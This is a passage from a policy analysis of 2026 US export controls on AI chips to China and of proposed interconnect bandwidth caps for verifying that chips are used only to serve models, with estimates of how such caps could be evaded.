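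Exporters must also show that their sales won't delay American orders and must list remote users in China and several other countries. Buyers must screen their own customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that chips passing through the United States on their way to China faced a 25% tariff.

Few H200s seem to have reached the Chinese mainland. In July, Li (2026) described deliveries as negligible even as Washington approved more buyers (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips arrived in August under China's own import licences, according to James (2026) (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

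Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that several large internet companies received about 10,000 chips each. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25. In November it said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

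The $2.4 billion can't cover all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, since that would put the price at $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Unless the 600,000 figure is wrong, Nvidia must have sold most of the chips in other quarters or not yet counted them as sales.

In 90 days, even 10,000 H200s running at 35% utilisation could complete a training run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more compute than Kimi K3 probably needed. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could in principle do three runs the size of Grok 4's at the same time. So for most of 2026, Beijing's import policy kept more computing power out of China than the American licensing system did.

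### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can train on chips without importing them. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that sellers have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. But Chinese companies could apparently still rent time on chips that others owned. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly to meet this demand.

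BIS responded with a rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19, 2026. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS will review applications case by case.

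The threshold converts into hardware and training compute like this:

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,832 TPP per H100 ≈ 758 H100s

758 × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 40% × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days

A tenant reaches the limit with fewer chips if the chips are newer. National Law Review rates a B300 at 54,000 TPP, so 223 of them exceed the threshold. That rating reflects the B300's speed on 4-bit numbers, which developers rarely use for a whole training run. A tenant training in 16-bit arithmetic would get about a third less done at the limit with B300s than with H100s.

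WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low". It is less than half of what a customer could have bought each year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan from January 2025 that the government never enforced. It is also low for frontier training, since a run the size of Grok 4's would take 53 years on 758 H100s. But a tenant just under the limit could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in less than five months, and a fixed limit will allow steadily more capable models as methods improve.

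The limit applies to almost any use of the chips, including by a Chinese company that rents them to serve customers in Singapore. The one exception is for systems that only recommend products or content. Such systems are a large part of the business of companies like ByteDance, and the same chips could train a language model, so the exception depends on honest reporting about what the tenant does. Katten points out that the exception also seems to contradict the rule's introduction, which says that operators of these systems will need a licence after 90 days.

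### What makes data centres "linked"

A company can't avoid the threshold just by splitting its chips between buildings, because BIS adds up the company's access across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The connection can be digital as well as physical. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) likewise describes separate sites that operate as a single pooled resource.

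This is a clear improvement on the repealed US order of 2023, which treated each data centre separately. Because it also sets no minimum connection speed, two sites that train copies of one model and exchange updates every 20 minutes would probably count as linked, even if their connection were no faster than a good office line.

The harder case is a tenant who rents from unrelated companies. A run the size of Kimi K3's needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and low-communication training might raise that by a quarter. Thirteen operators, each renting out just under 758 H100s, could supply that in 90 days. Each site would have about 60 TB of memory, enough for the 45 TB that a full copy of the model needs under the standard recipe. The sites might legally count as linked, but each operator would see only a customer below the threshold, and a chip seller needs a licence only if it knows about the whole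 arrangement.

This would be much harder on a large scale. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad. They would have to spread that capacity over some 1,360 unconnected sites to keep all of it below the threshold, and find operators willing to take the risk.

Sellers can't protect themselves by avoiding questions, because BIS expects them to obtain evidence of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide this evidence, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Holland & Knight adds that a customer from an unrestricted country also counts if it trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

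The rule also applies after chips are sold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs a licence if it starts renting that much capacity to Chinese companies, even if it has owned the chips for years. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one.

National Law Review concludes that the new rule doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in US data centres, because those chips have never been exported.

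### The 50% test, the added countries and the first objections

BIS also announced a broader reading of its 2023 rule, which already required a seller to get a licence if a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power. That test applies to data centres of any size. A Chinese tenant using 300 chips in a 500-chip H100 site would fall only under the old rule, while a tenant using 1,000 chips out of 10,000 would fall only under the new one.

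Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that Nvidia now requires its partners to provide 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. This policy addresses only the older test, so a site with 10,000 H100s could comply and still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the new threshold.

The rule adds a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. The requirement applies whatever the chips are for, but recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, though the other law firms mention only the first five countries. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced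 chips made in foreign factories.

Lawyers' strongest objections concern BIS's authority. WilmerHale points out that BIS had long told cloud companies that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed a new law. The House has passed the bill but the Senate hasn't. If a court agrees that BIS lacks the authority, it could strike down parts of the rule.

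The new reading of the 2023 rule is even more controversial because it means companies may have broken the law for three years without knowing it. BIS says the rule always meant this and advises companies to report their own violations. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past projects "contestable". That objection seems fair given BIS's earlier advice, but it affects who is liable for old contracts more than whether the new limit will work.

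### Stockpiles and smuggling

Because the US government has usually tightened its controls in stages, Chinese companies have had time to prepare. They reportedly had $5 billion of orders with Nvidia in August 2023, two months before the US restricted the A800 and H800, and ordered about $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) issued its HBM controls at the start of December 2024 but gave companies until December 31 to comply with them. Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM has lasted into 2026, delaying the effect of those controls, so production figures for 2026 and 2027 will be a better test of them than those for 2025.

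Smuggling has also weakened the controls, by an uncertain amount. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, about three-quarters of what it expects Huawei to make in all of 2026. The estimate's range runs from a serious leak to one that nearly doubles Huawei's annual contribution.

The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024 after seeing signs that chips might be reaching unauthorised users. Officials inspected the company in person and asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the government opened a criminal investigation in 2025. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed by June 2025. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it has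 hired outside lawyers to investigate.

The case shows that officials can find a suspicious buyer by following sales, but the inquiry was still open more than two years after it began. A company that obtained chips illegally could have finished several large training runs in that time.

Smuggled chips are also less useful than the same number bought openly, because buyers who receive them in small batches may struggle to build one large cluster and can't easily get Nvidia's help when something breaks. Rented chips have neither problem, which is probably why foreign data centres became so important to Chinese developers. These data centres make up more than a third of China's computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate, so the November rule affects more of it than ending smuggling completely probably would.

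### What limits Chinese developers

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which were legal to sell in China until October 2023. Its success is therefore evidence mainly against the 2022 link threshold, though critics often cite it as proof that the controls failed. DeepSeek's methods support a narrower criticism. Developers with fewer chips have a strong reason to use them well, and once they publish their methods, it is hard for any export rule to restore the part of the gap those methods closed.

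Chinese developers say that chips hold them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies could put vast amounts of compute into research while his team used most of its own to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. Meituan's main bottleneck was memory.

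In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that Chinese developers still tell him they prefer Nvidia chips, and that Chinese manufacturers can't keep up with demand. Developers who fall behind may be tempted to blame their hardware, but their behaviour supports what they say. Companies wouldn't go to the trouble of renting a million H100-equivalents abroad if they could get what they needed at home.

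This evidence can't show how capable Chinese models would have been without the controls. Before 2022, China already had fewer AI data centres than the United States and invested less in them, so export rules are only one cause of its shortage of compute.

### Whether the controls help China's chip industry

Supporters of the controls want to keep China's computing power small while AI is advancing quickly. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, argues in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule will help protect America's lead. The controls can help even if some chips get through. If they raise the price of computing or force developers to use worse hardware, they limit Chinese companies to fewer experiments and smaller training runs. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that more expensive chips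 will slow innovation at Chinese AI companies.

Li also makes the critics' main point, that the controls hand the whole Chinese market to domestic chipmakers. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for years that keeping American companies out would strengthen their Chinese competitors. When BIS opened the way for the H200, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. In the critics' view, the United States gives up revenue and influence for a lead that will last only until Chinese factories catch up.

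Chinese chipmakers can already sell everything they make, but at present they lack HBM and advanced manufacturing. Selling more H200s to China would therefore add to its computing power in the near term without reducing Huawei's output by much. The critics' argument is stronger over a longer period, because guaranteed sales pay for research, and developers who have to use Huawei's chips will gradually fix the software that now makes them hard to use.

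China's response to the H200 also weakens the claim that sales keep it dependent on American technology. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Beijing was willing to leave hundreds of thousands of good chips in storage to protect demand for domestic ones. Four years of American restrictions are probably part of the reason, but the United States can't count on winning the market back by relaxing them.

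The November rule may cost Nvidia less than the rule's opponents fear. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that it could reduce the company's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA. But Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expects no effect on total revenue because other customers are waiting for the same chips. If she is right, the rule will move computing power from Chinese tenants to other buyers, as its supporters want.

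The two sides differ most on how quickly China can replace what it loses. Triolo thinks Chinese supply could start to improve in 2027, after four years of work on the manufacturing tools that the United States cut off. Epoch AI's projections for 2028 suggest this improvement won't close the gap with Nvidia soon, but they assume that the controls on HBM and manufacturing equipment hold. Those controls matter more to China's long-term supply than access to H200s does, because a working HBM factory adds to China's computing power every year rather than once, as a shipment of chips does.

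## Capping links so that chips can serve models but not train them

The link threshold that the United States set in 2022 did little to hinder training, partly because it was as high as 600 GB/s per chip. Some researchers now propose a limit several hundred thousand times lower, around 1 MB/s, on the connections between whole groups of chips. Chips within a group could still exchange data at full speed, so each group could hold a large model and serve it to users. But the groups couldn't easily train a model together, because ordinary training requires sending far more data between them than the limit allows. A company or country could then show that its chips were serving models rather than training new ones, without revealing its code, data or weights.

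### Why serving needs so little communication

A company with many users runs many copies of its model. Each copy takes in text and produces text without needing data from the other copies. In ordinary training, however, the copies have to average their gradients after every step.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supervised their project. They assume that each copy runs on one group of closely connected chips, that gradients are 16-bit numbers and that a training step takes about 10 seconds:

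Training: 671 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, each way

Serving: 72 GPUs × 10,000 tokens per second × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second

The serving speed is near the top of what current hardware achieves. A training group needs about 10¹¹ bytes per second, and a serving group needs about 10⁶. Because training needs 100,000 times more, a bandwidth limit could separate the two even if both estimates were wrong by a factor of ten.

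### From fixed sets to bandwidth caps

In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed the first version of the idea, which built the limit into the chips themselves. Chips would be sold in a "fixed set" and could connect at high speed only to each other. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could work. The maker would authorise each chip to connect only to others in its set. The chips would test for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they found any.

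A fixed set is hard to maintain because chips in large clusters often fail, and the system has to accept replacements without letting in extra chips. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable version, in which each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any chip it exchanges data with. A regulator can raise or lower the number of chips each chip may connect to, but an attacker could try to forge the instruction that raises it.

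*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes moving the limit from the chips to the network equipment, so that it could also apply to chips already in use. Each group of chips would connect to the outside through a physical switch with two settings, normal speed and about 1 Mbit/s. Cameras and random inspections would show which setting was in use.

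The example uses Llama 3.1 405B and groups of 128 H100s, the number Meta used to hold each copy of the model during training.

| | Scher and Thiergart | Sarbakysh and Moskvin |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters |
| Group | 128 H100s | 72 GPUs |
| Ordinary training, each way | 131 GB/s | 134 GB/s |
| Serving text | 85 kB/s | 1.4 MB/s |
| Suggested limit | 125 kB/s (1 Mbit/s) | 125 kB/s to 1.25 MB/s (1–10 Mbit/s) |

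Scher and Thiergart assumed that low-communication methods could cut training traffic 10,000-fold, to 13 MB/s. A limit of 125 kB/s would make even that kind of training about 100 times slower, while leaving enough bandwidth to serve text.

They also checked whether a developer could put successive layers in different groups of chips and send activations between them. At 125 kB/s, a fairly narrow model could process only 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression raised that rate 100-fold, the run would still be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's.

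Scher and Thiergart assumed that each GPU would serve about 300 tokens per second, but serving has since become much faster. At the newer figure of 10,000, a 72-GPU rack would need 11 times the bandwidth they suggested. Compressing the text could solve this, since they allowed 17 bits per token but thought less than one would probably be enough. Even so, any fixed limit would need regular revision as chips and software improve.

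A bandwidth cap most resembles the network taps that Baker and colleagues describe, though it isn't among their six sources of evidence. Network taps let inspectors compare the data passing between chips with what the owner has declared, a comparison that Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. A cap doesn't require that comparison because inspectors need to know only how much data passes, but the amount of data can't show which model a group is serving.

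### A test on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two rented servers, each with two A100s, connected by a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. Software on each server recorded the traffic. They fine-tuned two existing language models across both servers for the training tests, and used models that generate text, images and video for the serving tests.

| Workload | Model | Traffic between servers |
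|---|---|---|
| Training a dense model | Llama 3.1 8B | 2–3 GB/s |
| Training a sparse model | Mixtral 3.7B | 2–3 GB/s |
| Serving text | Llama 2 70B | About 10 kB/s |
| Generating images | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks near 0.7 MB/s |
| Generating short videos | Wan2.2 | Under 1 MB/s, in widely spaced bursts |

Training used at least 200,000 times as much bandwidth as serving text. A cap of 1 MB/s would have allowed all three kinds of serving but made the training runs too slow to be useful. The monitoring software also detected a low-communication run that exchanged updates only every 500 steps, because each exchange caused a spike of 150–200 MB/s.

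The test confirms the difference between training and serving, but only for small models on old hardware. The training runs used full sharding across both servers, which sends weights as well as gradients. A developer trying to avoid attention could therefore have trained with less traffic. The text model fitted on one server, but operators often spread larger models over many.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that serving may look different at a leading laboratory. For example, some operators process users' prompts on one group of chips and generate the answers on another. The first group must send its cache of intermediate results, which is much larger than the text, to the second. Such an operator would have to put both groups inside the same cap or change how it serves the model.

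### What could get past the limit

The margin against low-communication training is smaller than the 100,000-fold gap suggests. Suppose a developer trained the dense example in groups of 128 H100s, exchanged updates every 500 steps and compressed them as heavily as in the Covenant-72B run. Each update would be about 11 GB, and the chips would do about 52 minutes of work between exchanges. At 1 MB/s, sending an update would take just over three hours. If the chips kept working during transfers, the run would take about 3.6 times as long as Meta's, or roughly nine months. At 125 kB/s, it would take about six years.

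Nobody has shown that this combination works with 128 copies of a model this large, and it would probably produce a worse model than ordinary training. The developer would also need a server outside the cap to merge the updates and compress the result. But a nine-month run might still be worth doing. A limit meant to stop a determined developer should therefore be closer to 125 kB/s than 1 MB/s, and serving at modern speeds would fit under it only with good compression.

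Generating images makes a low limit harder to keep. In the test, generating one image every two seconds produced peaks of 0.7 MB/s. If all four GPUs in the test shared that work, a 72-GPU rack producing images at the same rate per GPU would peak at about 13 MB/s. That is as much traffic as Scher and Thiergart allowed for low-communication training of the dense example, and newer GPUs would produce images faster.

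Setting separate limits on incoming and outgoing data, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, would help. A group of chips that generates images receives short prompts and sends out large files, while a group that trains a model must both send and receive large updates. A tight limit on incoming data would therefore hinder training without affecting image generation much, but it wouldn't suit a service whose users upload images or video.

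Loading a model quickly also requires exceeding the cap. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB at 16 bits, which would take 75 days to load at 125 kB/s and more than nine days at 1 MB/s. Scher and Thiergart would let the owner switch to full speed briefly, perhaps once every 48 hours. But in the time it takes to load a model, copies could instead exchange a full set of updates. At the speed of Meta's run, they could do this about every 28,000 steps, a far longer gap than those at which low-communication training has worked well. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a safer way to load a model, in which the weights go first to a server the inspectors trust. The server would check the weights and pass them on, so data would flow only into the group.

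Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem, because the text generation that makes up most of the work would fit under the cap. Each group would still need new weights as the model improves, but these updates could be much smaller with methods such as LoRA, which train only a small fraction of a model's weights, so only that part has to be sent. If the trained part were 0.1% of the size of the dense example, each update would be 0.8 GB and take about 13 minutes to send at 1 MB/s.

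Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test either method and say the cap may not work against them. That considerably weakens the case for the cap, since developers now get much of their models' ability from reinforcement learning. Scher and Thiergart see a similar risk if developers come to spend most of their training compute on generating synthetic training data. A cap looks much better suited to preventing large pre-training runs than to preventing improvements to existing models.

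The cap also doesn't restrict training inside a group. At 35% utilisation, 128 H100s could do about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, nearly as much as the Covenant-72B training run. In less than nine months, they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would ban training.

Capping the links between groups of chips restricts training less when the groups are larger. Google's Ironwood pod connects 9,216 chips with fast links and could do almost 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, more than the dense example needs. Regulators would therefore have to divide such a pod into smaller groups, not just limit its outside connections. But groups that are too small can't serve large models efficiently.

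### Software, network hardware or chips

A cap is only as reliable as the equipment that enforces or monitors it. The simplest option is software on the owner's servers, as in the four-GPU test. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install it with a couple of person-weeks of work and no new hardware. But they admit that the owner, who would control the whole system, could easily falsify the reports. Their monitor also took readings only every 15 seconds, so a cheating owner could try to send data between readings until a second alarm, set at 2 GB per hour, went off. A hard limit on bandwidth wouldn't leave these gaps between readings.

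Separate network hardware would be harder to fool. In its job notice *AI Verification*, Amodo Design describes itself as a hardware engineering firm that works with start-ups, universities and governments. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that in 2026 Amodo built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of each tray of chips in a rack, using data processing units (DPUs), which are network processors that run their own software separately from a server's main processors. They call the work a success but give no measurements, so their report is better evidence that engineers can build such a limiter than that it would withstand an attack.

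Research on network taps gives a rough idea of what a limiter would cost. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would add less than 0.01% to its cost, and optical taps on its internal links about 0.2–1.5%. For a $7.5 billion expansion like the one at Abilene, that would be less than $750,000 for the outside connections and $15–113 million for the internal links. A limiter might cost less than a tap on the same link because it doesn't have to copy or analyse the data.

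The inspectors would need to know that the owner hasn't altered the device, and the owner would need to know that it isn't leaking secrets. Cankaya suggests keeping taps simple enough to inspect and letting the owner see everything they send to the inspectors. Both should be easier with a cap, which only needs to report how much data has passed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a broader scheme that needs a separate data centre verified by both sides as well as special hardware in existing data centres, whereas a cap would need only the hardware.

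Limits built into chips would be hardest to remove but take longest to introduce. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all data leaving a chip and giving the keys only to chips it may connect to. The H100 can already encrypt its connection to the server's main processor, but NVLink would probably need new encryption hardware. A limit on NVLink alone would leave a slower route open through the main processor.

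| | Readiness | Cost | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the owner's servers | Available now, tested on four GPUs | A couple of person-weeks | Inspectors must believe the owner's reports |
| Separate network hardware | Amodo prototype in 2026; Scher and Thiergart expected less than two years of development | Probably no more than 1–2% of the data centre | Both sides must trust the device, and inspectors must rule out other links |
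| Limits built into chips | Probably needs new chip designs | Development, plus replacing or separately monitoring older chips | Both sides must trust the chipmaker and the protection against tampering |

Separate network hardware currently looks like the best of the three options for an agreement between rival countries. It can work with existing chips, and inspectors can examine it without trusting the owner's software.

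Whichever option they choose, inspectors also have to look for hidden connections. Low-communication training of the dense example might need 13 MB/s, or about 105 Mbit/s, which a good mobile phone connection can provide. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest putting each group in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. O'Gara and colleagues warn that, instead of tampering with every chip, a cheat might have to compromise only a few devices to carry averaged gradients between groups.

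An owner could also openly stop complying. Limits in network equipment are easy to reverse, which makes them more acceptable to countries that may want to leave an agreement later, but also means a country could restore its full training capacity soon after leaving. An agreement meant to last for decades would probably need limits in the chips as well, although Scher and Thiergart point out that a country could eventually make its own unregulated chips.

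In the near term, caps could reduce how much of a company's computing capacity inspectors have to examine closely. OpenAI, for instance, used about half its compute in 2025 to serve users. If such a company capped the links between its serving groups, inspectors could spend most of their time on the other half. They would still have to check the capped groups for reinforcement learning and small training runs, and they would need sales records or other evidence to find chips the company hadn't declared.
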